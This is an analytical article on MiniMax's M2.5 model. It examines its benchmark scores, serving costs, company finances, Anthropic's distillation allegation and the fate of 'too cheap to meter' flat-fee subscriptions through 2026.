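OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in models' training data, because the problems come from public projects and companies train on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of problems or of the developers' own fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that could have come only from the project's later release notes. OpenAI did not test M2.5 for this, but MiniMax very probably trained it on some of the same projects.

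OpenAI had a reason to dislike the benchmark, since GPT-5.2 trailed three rivals on it, but the research group Epoch AI also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of faulty problems at 5–10%, well below OpenAI's figure. It also reports that models scored significantly higher after it improved the program in which they work, another reason not to read much into a gap of one or two points. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

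Harder tests can show differences between models that SWE-Bench Verified does not. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%, according to figures collected in *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* by Entrpi, an individual developer. Sonnet and Flash were only eight points apart on SWE-rebench. Entrpi measured 13.3% for MiniMax's later model M3. There is no DeepSWE figure for M2.5, but it performed almost identically to Gemini 3 Flash on the two easier tests, so it might well have done badly too.

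### The Artificial Analysis results

Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, in use when M2.5 came out, averages ten tests of agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and general abilities. Artificial Analysis gave M2.5 a score of 42 the day after its launch, two points more than M2.1. Two other Chinese open-weight models scored higher, GLM-5 with 50 and Kimi K2.5 with 47.

The Western models MiniMax compared M2.5 to also scored higher. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* puts GPT-5.2 at 51, Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48. Opus 4.6 scored 53 at maximum effort, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026). M2.5 was 6 to 11 points behind these models on an index where the best model scored just over 50.

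One of the ten tests, GDPval-AA, resembles the office work for which MiniMax advertised M2.5. The models get a command line and web access and must produce documents, slides and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. An automated judge compares the results in pairs, and these comparisons determine the models' Elo ratings, as in chess. M2.5 scored 1,215, up from 1,079 for M2.1. GPT-5.2 scored 1,442 and Opus 4.5 scored 1,403, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was about 144 points above GPT-5.2.

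In the Elo system, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. By this formula, GPT-5.2 would beat M2.5 79% of the time and Opus 4.6 would beat it 89% of the time. MiniMax had reported an average win rate of 59.0% for M2.5 against "other mainstream models" in GDPval-MM, its in-house test based on the same set of tasks. Both results can be true if M2.5 faced weaker models on average in MiniMax's test, but M2.5 was clearly behind the best Western models at this kind of work.

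Artificial Analysis also measured a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The rate sounds worse than it is because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, M2.5 answered 25 correctly, answered 66 incorrectly and declined 9.

M2.1 gave slightly fewer right answers, 22 out of 100, but only about 52 wrong ones, because it declined to answer more often. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it fell from −30 for M2.1 to −41 for M2.5. M2.5's guessing matters little when an agent can run tests on its code and correct the mistakes, but it matters a lot when someone asks a factual question and can't easily check the answer.

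### Cheaper Western models

If M2.5 was weaker than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the fairer comparison is with Western models of about its own quality. All the large American companies sell smaller models at much lower prices than their best ones:

| Model | Input | Output | Output, against M2.5 | SWE-Bench Verified, developers' own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.20 | – | 75.8% |
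| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 2.5 times | 75.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 4.2 times | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | 1.7 times | 59.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20 | $0.50 | 0.4 times | not listed |

The prices for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are the ones VentureBeat published when M2.5 launched. OpenAI reported 71.0% for GPT-5 mini, at high reasoning effort and without 23 of the problems. That differs by 11 points from the developers' figure, which may come from an older version of their program. The gap again shows how much the setup affects the score.

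Gemini 3 Flash is the closest match to M2.5. The two models had the same score on SWE-Bench Verified, and on SWE-rebench Gemini solved 52.5% of the problems and M2.5 solved 54.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini cost $0.26 per problem on SWE-rebench, exactly twice as much as M2.5 rather than ten to twenty times as much. Over five attempts, it solved 68.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 63.2% for M2.5, so it may even have been the better model for customers who can afford retries.

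M2.5 also had similarly priced competitors. Step-3.5-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, solved 59.6% of SWE-rebench's problems at $0.14 each. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was cheaper than M2.5 for both input and output, but without a score from the same tests it is hard to judge its value for money.

### When is a weaker model good enough?

Zhu, in *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*, reported that M2.5 trailed GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 on some broad benchmarks. According to Zhu, MiniMax credited the model's small number of active parameters and low price with making it the most used model on OpenRouter. For the many tasks that don't need the best model, a lower price is a real saving.

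On SWE-rebench, one attempt with M2.5 costs $0.99 less than one with Opus 4.6 but fails 10.7 percentage points more often. As a rough estimate, M2.5 is therefore cheaper overall if each additional failure costs the customer less than about $9, or nine minutes of work for someone who costs $60 an hour. M2.5 makes sense for a company that sorts thousands of support messages and loses a few cents with each mistake. For a programmer who has to find out why a fix doesn't work, Opus could easily be cheaper overall despite its higher price.

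If automatic tests reliably detect failures, customers can also combine the two models by having an agent try M2.5 first and pass only the unsolved problems to Opus. At SWE-rebench's rates, this would cost about $0.64 per problem, 43% less than using Opus for everything, and should solve at least as many problems. The saving is much smaller than the gap in list prices because Opus still handles 45% of the problems, which account for most of the cost.

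OpenRouter's ranking is weaker evidence for MiniMax's argument. It shows that many developers found M2.5 good enough for something. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most. Large users of Claude or GPT also often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Against Western prices in late 2026

By late 2026, M2.5's list price was unchanged, and the ratio depended even more on the Western model chosen for comparison. Output from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at $20, costs 17 times as much as M2.5's, down from 21 times for Opus 4.6. For input, the ratio fell from 17 to 13. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. That saving is larger than the cut in list prices, presumably because the newer model uses fewer tokens, which comparisons of list prices don't take into account.

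Anthropic's most capable models moved in the other direction. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1's price in early November as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 33 times M2.5's input price and 42 times its output price. The gap in ability had also grown. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in June, on a revised version of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56, while MiniMax's M3 scored 44. A task cost $3.25 on average with Fable 5 and $1.78 with Opus 4.8.

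MiniMax could still compete on price with somewhat older Western models. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) found that M3 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 on its benchmark of demanding software work at a much lower cost, although no open-weight model ranked in the top eight. But Western companies were also competing harder on the cost of finished tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that, over most of the range of cost per task, no other model it had tested scored as high as these two for the same money or less.

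## Does MiniMax's price cover its costs, and why do Western labs charge more?

M2.5's price probably covers the cost of the chips that serve it, but MiniMax's revenue falls far short of covering its research. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that the company had $20.8 million left in that half-year after the direct cost of its services, and spent $296.9 million on research and development. Anthropic, the Western lab with the most detailed public accounts, now pays for its research out of sales. Western labs probably also run much larger models, though they don't publish the sizes, and many of their customers will pay a lot for the best model available.

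### What the chips cost

M2.5's list prices average $0.75 per million tokens for equal amounts of input and output. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the hardware costs about $0.27 on H200 chips at a similar speed, or 36% of the price. With eight times as much input as output, the price averages $0.40 and the hardware costs about $0.14, almost the same share. The share is higher for M2.5-Lightning, at about 64%. At its launch prices, an equal mix brought in $1.35 per million tokens, and the hardware costs about $0.86.

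These estimates come from tests without caching, so they are a poor guide to the cost of serving agents. Suppose an agent sends M2.5 140,000 tokens, 139,000 of them cached, and receives a 1,000-token answer. MiniMax charges $0.0042 for the cached input, $0.0003 for the new input and $0.0012 for the answer, or $0.0057 in total. Four H200s can hold nine such requests at a time and write at most about 450 tokens per second across all nine. At $1.22 per chip-hour, writing the answer costs at least $0.0030.

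So generating the answer costs MiniMax two and a half times what it charges for the output, and the charge for cached input makes up the difference. By the same calculation, MiniMax would lose money on any answer longer than about 2,500 tokens. It can lower the cost by drafting several tokens at once or storing the KV cache in fewer bits, but the real cost could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the chips do nothing except read memory at full speed.

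### What the hardware estimate leaves out

Providers pay for their chips whether or not customers are using them. If M2.5's chips are busy half the time, the hardware cost for an equal mix doubles from $0.27 to $0.54 per million tokens. If they are busy 36% of the time, the cost equals the price. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells financial data and research, says that for language models in general, how fully a provider uses its chips determines the real cost, and that a price cut without better hardware or fuller use reduces the provider's margin.

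SemiAnalysis's hourly costs are also for a very large cloud company that owns its chips, while MiniMax has mostly rented its chips. At the end of 2025, MiniMax owned only $1.6 million of property and equipment. If renting doubles the hourly cost, MiniMax has to keep the chips busy 72% of the time to break even. It owned $74.9 million of property and equipment by June 2026, so it may have started buying chips. But depreciation on all of its property and equipment was $2.3 million in the half-year to June, while the direct cost of its services was $95.8 million.

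US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and older chips are more expensive to use. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the older H100 costs roughly twice as much per token as the B200. MiniMax hasn't said which chips it uses for M2.5. Computing power was also scarce in China when the model came out. That month, MiniMax's competitor Zhipu publicly asked for help with a shortage, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*.

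Labour adds little to the cost of serving a token. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax put labour at 1.4% of the direct cost of its services in the first nine months of 2025. Renting cloud computers to run the models made up 92.7%, and most of the rest was commission for app stores and other sales channels.

### Other companies sell M2.5 too

Any company can host M2.5 without paying for its development, so the hosts' prices are a second test. In February 2026, DeepInfra charged $0.27 for input and $0.95 for output. An equal mix averages $0.61, 19% less than MiniMax charged. Fireworks and Together AI later served M2.7, which has the same architecture, at MiniMax's prices and at higher speeds.

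DeepInfra's price is decent evidence that M2.5 can be served for less than $0.61. MiniMax might sell the model below cost to build its reputation, but DeepInfra has no such interest in promoting another company's model.

It isn't proof, because hosts may accept a loss to sell customers other services or to earn a little from chips that would otherwise stand idle. Some also cut their costs in ways that can slightly change the model's answers, as Together AI did with its 4-bit weights. Still, Artificial Analysis later counted four providers of M2.5 with median prices equal to MiniMax's, and several companies are unlikely to keep selling the same model at a loss for months.

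The hosts also limit what MiniMax can charge. If MiniMax raised M2.5's price to pay for research, customers could get the same model from a host instead. This may be why MiniMax required companies to get its permission before using M2.7 commercially.

### MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax counts the cost of running its models for customers as a cost of sales, and the cost of training them as research and development. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, is therefore a fair measure of whether its prices cover the cost of running the models. In 2025 it made a gross profit of $20.1 million on revenue of $79.0 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). That is a margin of 25.4%, up from 12.2% in 2024.

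Most of that revenue came from consumer apps, which have much lower margins than the platform on which developers buy tokens. MiniMax gave separate figures in the draft prospectus:

| Gross margin | Open Platform and other enterprise services | Consumer apps | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75.1% | −380.2% | −24.7% |
| 2024 | 63.2% | −8.1% | 12.2% |
| January to September 2025 | 69.4% | 4.7% | 23.3% |

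A margin of 69.4% is close to the 64% that the hardware estimate implies for M2.5. But the figures end before MiniMax released M2, and they include revenue from more than token usage. Some firms paid to run MiniMax's models on their own systems, which costs MiniMax almost nothing in computing, and others paid for reserved computing capacity.

MiniMax has not published separate margins for 2026. For the whole company, it reported revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of the year and a gross margin of 17.9%, which is correct for a gross profit of $20.8 million. MiniMax presented this as an improvement on the 12.1% of a year earlier. But the margin had been much higher in between, as subtracting the company's published totals from one another shows:

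| Period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $30.4 million | $3.7 million | 12.1% |
| July to September 2025 | $23.0 million | $8.8 million | 38.2% |
| October to December 2025 | $25.6 million | $7.6 million | 29.7% |
| January to June 2026 | $116.6 million | $20.8 million | 17.9% |

The company's overall margin more than halved even though its higher-margin business, Open Platform and other enterprise services, was growing fastest. That business brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, eight times as much as a year earlier and 63% of total revenue. If both parts of the company had kept their 2025 margins, the overall margin would have risen to about 46%.

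The platform's margin has almost certainly fallen a lot. If the consumer apps broke even in the first half of 2026, the platform's margin was 28%. It could have stayed at 69.4% only if the apps lost $30.5 million on revenue of $42.6 million, but they had just become profitable before research and marketing costs.

A platform margin of 28% would mean that serving cost 72% of revenue, twice the share in the hardware estimate for M2.5. Rented and idle chips could easily account for the difference. MiniMax credits part of the platform's growth to its Token Plan, and subscribers who use most of their allowance can pay much less per token than the list price. The figures also include M2.7 and, towards the end of the period, the larger M3. M2.5 sold at list price may therefore have earned a margin considerably above 28%.

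### Is the price a subsidy?

MiniMax spent $3.86 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Of that, $0.82 went to serving customers, $2.55 to research and development, $0.26 to administration and $0.23 to marketing. The company reported an adjusted loss of $293.0 million, which leaves out share-based pay, the cost of the stock market listing and changes in the value of its financial liabilities. The adjusted loss for all of 2025 was $250.9 million.

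Investors cover the difference. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June. In July it raised about $2 billion more by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. Together, these sums would pay for more than five years of losses at the same rate, or about four if MiniMax has to repay the bonds.

MiniMax's official 2025 loss of $1.87 billion greatly exaggerates how far its costs exceed its revenue. About $1.6 billion of the loss came from revaluing financial liabilities, according to asiabits' *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses*. Before its listing, MiniMax had to record its investors' preferred shares as a liability, which grew as the company became more valuable. Those shares have since converted to ordinary shares, so the effect has largely disappeared.

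You can fairly call M2.5's price subsidised if you count research as a cost. MiniMax could answer that research is an investment, that each additional token brings in more than it costs to serve, and that research costs will be spread over more customers. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was growing quickly, passing $150 million in February 2026, according to asiabits, and reaching $400 million by April, according to the research company Sacra.

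But MiniMax has to keep training new models. M2.5 was its newest for only about five weeks, and if the company stopped, it would soon have little to sell except old models that others host just as cheaply. Revenue growth also does much less to cover research costs when the gross margin is thin. At a margin of 17.9%, MiniMax would need 17 times as much revenue to pay for its research, marketing and administration in the first half of 2026, compared with 4.4 times as much at the platform's old margin of 69.4%.

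Investors' money could account for a large part of the price gap, but probably not all of it. To cover all of its operating costs in the first half of 2026 without losing any customers, MiniMax would have had to multiply its prices by 3.86. M2.5's output would then cost $4.63 per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, at $25, would still cost 5.4 times as much, and GPT-5.2, at $14, would cost three times as much. This estimate is rough because the operating costs include research on video and speech models, and some customers would leave if prices nearly quadrupled.

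### What Western labs earn

Anthropic first published detailed accounts on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, which a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That share varied a lot from quarter to quarter.

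In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, when MiniMax released M2.5, computing still took about 71% of revenue. So when MiniMax compared prices, investors were helping to pay for Claude too. Computing's share of revenue fell to 48% in the second quarter, when Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). It rose again to 58% in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra.

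Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half of the year. This is the share of revenue left after operating costs, including research but excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash items. The margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic reported a headline loss of $80 billion for the first half, but almost all of it came from revaluing convertible notes, much like MiniMax's loss in 2025.

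These figures don't give Anthropic's gross margin because, as Sacra points out, the computing bill covers more than serving customers. If the whole bill had gone to serving customers, and serving them had no other direct costs, the margin would have been 52% in the second quarter. Any computing used for research would make the true margin higher, and other direct costs, such as sales commissions, would make it lower. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, uses a far higher figure, which must leave out much of the computing bill.

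Anthropic's sales through other companies add to the uncertainty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud marketplaces, and these sales bring in over 40% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). They criticise Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each of these companies or earns through them.

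There is less information about OpenAI. A newsletter by thesynthesisai, *The Margin*, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 40% in 2024 and about 33% in early 2026. Those figures cover ChatGPT as well as the API, so the margin on GPT-5.2 sold by the token could be quite different. Google doesn't report a margin for Gemini.

### How much of the gap is margin?

Higher margins explain little of the price gap if company-wide figures apply to individual models. If serving costs 48% of what Anthropic charges and 72% of what MiniMax charges, Anthropic would charge 1.5 times as much for a model that cost the same to run. Output from Opus 4.6 is priced at 21 times as much as output from M2.5, so it would still have to cost about 14 times as much to produce. If only half of Anthropic's computing bill went on serving, margins would explain a factor of three and production costs the remaining factor of seven.

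Anthropic's margin on output sold at the list price may well be higher than that. Opus 4.6's output price is 45 times the $0.56 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis estimated for running DeepSeek R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. For serving to take up 48% of the price, Opus would have to cost 21 times as much to run as R1. A very large model might cost that much, especially with long texts and many idle chips, but a high margin seems at least as likely. If the margin is high, Anthropic could be spending much of it on research computing and on subscribers who use more than they pay for.

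Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could settle much of this by publishing the sizes of their models. But the number of active parameters does not determine the price. DeepSeek V3.2 has nearly four times as many active parameters as M2.5, yet DeepSeek charged about a third as much as MiniMax for output.

### Research and the best model

Western labs spend far more on research than MiniMax, but they also have far more revenue to pay for it. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $180 million on cloud computing, including some $142 million for training. Anthropic's computing bill for the same months was $4.38 billion, 24 times as much. MiniMax still spends much more on research for each dollar of revenue, so research spending relative to sales doesn't explain Anthropic's higher prices. Anthropic's sales now pay for its research, whereas MiniMax relies on its investors.

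Anthropic also has contracts to buy $630 billion of computing, by Tully's count, and it can't cancel 70% of that. These future bills give it a strong reason to keep prices high as long as customers accept them.

So far, many customers do pay Western labs' higher prices. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers who each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. For these firms, the price of tokens may matter less than the cost of a failed task. On SWE-rebench's coding problems, Opus 4.6 was cheaper overall than M2.5 if each additional failure cost the customer more than about $9. A lab with the best model can charge more because it fails less often, even if its chips cost no more to run. This probably explains a good part of the price gap, but we can't say how much without knowing how many customers would leave at each price.

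### Cheap training and Chinese competition

The final training run for a model like M2.5 can be cheap. M2's main training took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, not counting attention. An H200 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training ran at 40% of that speed, it would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $2 an hour. M2.5 has the same design, but MiniMax trained it further on coding and other agent tasks and hasn't published what that cost.

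MiniMax spent about $250 million on research in 2025, a hundred times as much. The rest presumably went to experiments, video and speech models, training models to act as agents, and researchers' pay. Using only 10 billion parameters at a time saves money on the final run, but that run is a small part of what MiniMax spends.

Competition keeps MiniMax's price low even when its costs would justify a higher one. According to Digital Today, MiniMax released M2 during a Chinese price war, and its competitors include start-ups such as Moonshot AI as well as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can subsidise cheap models from their other businesses. Several of these competitors also publish their models' weights. To charge Anthropic's prices, a Chinese lab would need a model clearly better than those of other Chinese labs, and M2.5 was behind two of those on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when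 it came out.

### The distillation allegation

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after MiniMax released M2.5, Anthropic offered another explanation for the rapid progress of Chinese labs. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Labs commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

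Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax. Those attributed to MiniMax focused on agentic coding and tool use, the main strengths MiniMax advertised in M2.5. Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from data attached to the requests and the computer systems involved, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

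The post does not name M2.5. Anthropic said it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and M2.5 was the latest MiniMax model when the accusation appeared. The timing would fit M2.5, which came out shortly after Opus 4.6, but it would also fit M2.1, which came out about a month after Opus 4.5.

MiniMax does not appear to have replied in public. Others have defended the Chinese labs, mostly in response to later accusations. In June, after Anthropic made a similar claim about Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. In July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according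 to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

Tian's point about distillation in general doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger, because Anthropic described how it traced the requests to MiniMax but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. Anthropic also competes with MiniMax and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. But Anthropic specified the number, subject and timing of the exchanges, and MiniMax would be in a good position to dispute the accusation if it were false. It seems likely that MiniMax made some large-scale use of Claude, but how much this improved M2.5 is unknown.

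The 13 million exchanges would have been cheap. At Opus 4.6's list prices, they would have cost about $455,000 if each had 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, or about $1.6 million if each had 20,000 input tokens and the same output. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers would total 13 billion tokens, about 0.04% of the 29.2 trillion on which MiniMax first trained M2. But worked examples of an agent fixing software are much more useful than ordinary text for training a model to do that work, and producing them without a stronger model could take a lot of experiments and computing.

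Distillation would not make M2.5 cheaper to run, since a model with 10 billion active parameters needs the same chips however it was trained. It could lower the price indirectly if it made such a small model good enough to compete with larger ones. Otherwise, it would mainly reduce MiniMax's research costs, which its customers weren't paying for.

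## Did intelligence become too cheap to meter?

Intelligence did not become too cheap to meter. Developers used M2.5 on a huge scale, but MiniMax kept metering their use. In June 2026 it also began counting tokens for subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee. By October, MiniMax was selling a newer model at half M2.5's price, but its most capable model, M4, costs about 2.6 times as much as M2.5.

### From electricity to language models

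The phrase comes from a speech that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave to the National Association of Science Writers in New York on 16 September 1954. He said that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also looked forward to longer lives and an end to famines, so he was describing a vision of the future more than forecasting electricity prices.

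On 18 July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, introduced the small model GPT-4o mini on X with the words "towards intelligence too cheap to meter". The model cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp" and that he expected its cost to fall eventually to near that of electricity, which most people still pay for by the kilowatt-hour.

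"Too cheap to meter" can mean that the price is so low that customers don't keep track of what they use. MiniMax seems to have meant this when it said that users of M2.5 would not need to worry about cost. Taken literally, the phrase means that the supplier charges a flat fee and doesn't measure use. Neither meaning implies the other. For example, few people count the glasses of water they drink, even though many of them have a water meter.

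A flat, unmetered fee makes sense if supplying a little more costs almost nothing, or less than measuring it. Neither is true of language models. Every output token takes time on expensive chips, and counting tokens adds almost no cost because the software already processes each one.

### Did customers stop counting?

KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* reports that by February 2026, customers were using more than six times as many tokens a day with the M2 series as in December. Token use in the Coding Plan, MiniMax's subscription for programmers, rose more than tenfold.

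A price cut can't explain this growth, because M2, M2.1 and M2.5 all had the same list price. Better models and more work by agents are more likely causes. The faster growth in the Coding Plan suggests that people make more requests when extra ones cost them nothing, but MiniMax may also have gained many new subscribers.

On OpenRouter, M2.5 was processing 1.75 trillion tokens a week by mid-March and had been the most used model for five straight weeks, according to DoNews' *MiniMax“变相涨价”，用户究竟在不满什么？* (2026), a column about a change to MiniMax's subscriptions. At the $0.21 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis calculated for a typical mix, that is about $370,000 a week, or $19 million a year, shared between MiniMax and the other companies that host the model.

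These figures show that M2.5 was popular, but they don't show that its users ignored the price. If developers chose it partly because it was cheap, as MiniMax said, they were still comparing prices.

A low price per token can also add up to a large bill. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, and each keeps five agents running on the standard version of M2.5 for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for a total of a million agent-hours. If the agents work as they did in MiniMax's tests on software problems, they use about 4.6 trillion tokens a year. With 90% of the input cached, each agent-hour costs about $0.47 and the company pays $470,000 a year. Without caching, it pays $1.55 million.

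The cheaper bill comes to $4,700 per programmer, less than 5% of a $100,000 salary. The company might consider that money well spent, but it would certainly track it. But someone who asks M2.5 a few dozen short questions a day would spend about a dollar a month, which is too little to be worth tracking.

### What happened to the flat fee

MiniMax's subscriptions came closer to being literally too cheap to meter. When M2.5 was its newest model, MiniMax sold the Coding Plan for $10 to $50 a month, or $40 to $150 with access to the faster version. The cheapest plan allowed 100 prompts every five hours, and the most expensive allowed 2,000. These limits didn't depend on how many tokens a prompt used. According to DoNews, the plan's main attraction in China was that it had no weekly limit.

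MiniMax's subscription was a very good deal for anyone who ran agents. In May 2026, the company sold a plan in China for 49 yuan a month, about $7, that allowed 1,500 requests to M2.7 every five hours. An agent that sends 68 requests to fix one software problem could work through 22 problems within that limit. At M2.7's list prices, with 90% of the input cached, those 22 problems would cost almost $10. A subscriber running four agents at once could therefore use requests worth more than the monthly fee in one afternoon. Even if serving the requests cost MiniMax only a third of the list price, it would lose money on that subscriber after three such afternoons.

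In March, MiniMax renamed the Coding Plan the Token Plan and added images, speech and other services. On 1 June, when it released M3, it began to deduct tokens instead of requests and added a weekly limit. MiniMax hadn't warned its subscribers, and many complained or asked for refunds. DoNews cites a user whose plan had allowed about 1,500 requests every five hours and now allowed only 300 to 500.

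MiniMax apologised the same evening. It let people who had subscribed before 22 March keep using M2.7 and M3 without a weekly limit. Those who had subscribed from 22 March to 5 June got a 50% higher weekly limit for M3, and everyone else got the new terms.

Under those terms, the flat fee is a prepaid amount of metered use. According to MiniMax's *Token Plan Overview*, each request reduces a subscriber's allowance according to its ordinary API price. Subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade, pay by the token or use prepaid credits. MiniMax's *Token Plan* prices 1,000 credits at $1 and also deducts them at list price.

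The M Plan, which followed in the autumn, works much the same way. MiniMax advises subscribers who often reach their limit to choose less reasoning for simple tasks, start new conversations when appropriate and include only the files a task needs. This is sensible advice for saving tokens, but people wouldn't need it if they didn't have to worry about cost. MiniMax also says it may tighten limits when demand is high, and recommends paying by the token for production use, meaning software a company runs for its own customers or staff.

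A flat fee can still be useful because it protects subscribers from unexpectedly large bills, but it no longer exempts them from metering. Since October, MiniMax has also sold the M Plan through a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. Tmall already had a "token top-up centre" for several AI companies, as Liu reported in *MiniMax开设天猫官方旗舰店，token套餐首单5折* (2026), so customers can buy tokens there much as they buy credit for a prepaid phone.

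### Prices after M2.5

MiniMax released four more language models in 2026. The last column of the table applies each model's prices to the software problem from MiniMax's tests of M2.5, with the same number of tokens and 90% of the input cached:

| Model | Active parameters | Input | Output | Cached read | One software problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5, February | 10 billion | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.03 | $0.36 |
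| M2.7, March | 10 billion | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.06 | $0.45 |
| M3, June, full price | 23 billion | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.12 | $0.90 |
| M3, after the discount | 23 billion | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.06 | $0.45 |
| M3.1 Flash, October | 23 billion | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.015 | $0.18 |
| M4, December | 66 billion | $0.80 | $3.10 | $0.05 | $0.85 |

The prices for M2.7 and M3 come from MiniMax's October price page. M2.7 is as cheap as M2.5 for input and output, but MiniMax doubled the price of cached input, which raises an agent's bill by about a quarter if nothing else changes.

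M2.7 also came with a stricter licence. According to SemiAnalysis, companies need permission for commercial use and must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". The permission rule doesn't seem to have protected MiniMax from cheaper hosts. In October, the price-comparison site ModelIndex listed M2.7 from $0.21 for input and $0.84 for output, 30% below MiniMax's own price.

MiniMax tried to charge more for M3. The full price was twice that of M2.5, and it doubled again for requests with more than 512,000 input tokens. MiniMax offered a 50% discount at first, and analysts at JPMorgan, cited by DoNews, wanted to see whether customers would stay once it ended. By October, MiniMax described the discount as permanent, which left M3 at M2.5's price for input and output.

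Competition is the most likely reason. DeepSeek had released its V4 model in late April and permanently cut its price by 75%, and Xiaomi had also lowered its prices. MiniMax would have struggled to charge twice as much for M3 unless developers found it clearly better than these cheaper models.

MiniMax then halved M2.5's prices with M3.1 Flash, released on 19 October, which also has no surcharge for long inputs. According to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026), MiniMax said M3.1 Flash cost 70% less overall to use than M3. For the software problem in the table, the lower prices alone save 60%. An agent with a larger share of cached input could save more, since the price of cached input fell by 75%. M3.1 Flash may also need fewer tokens.

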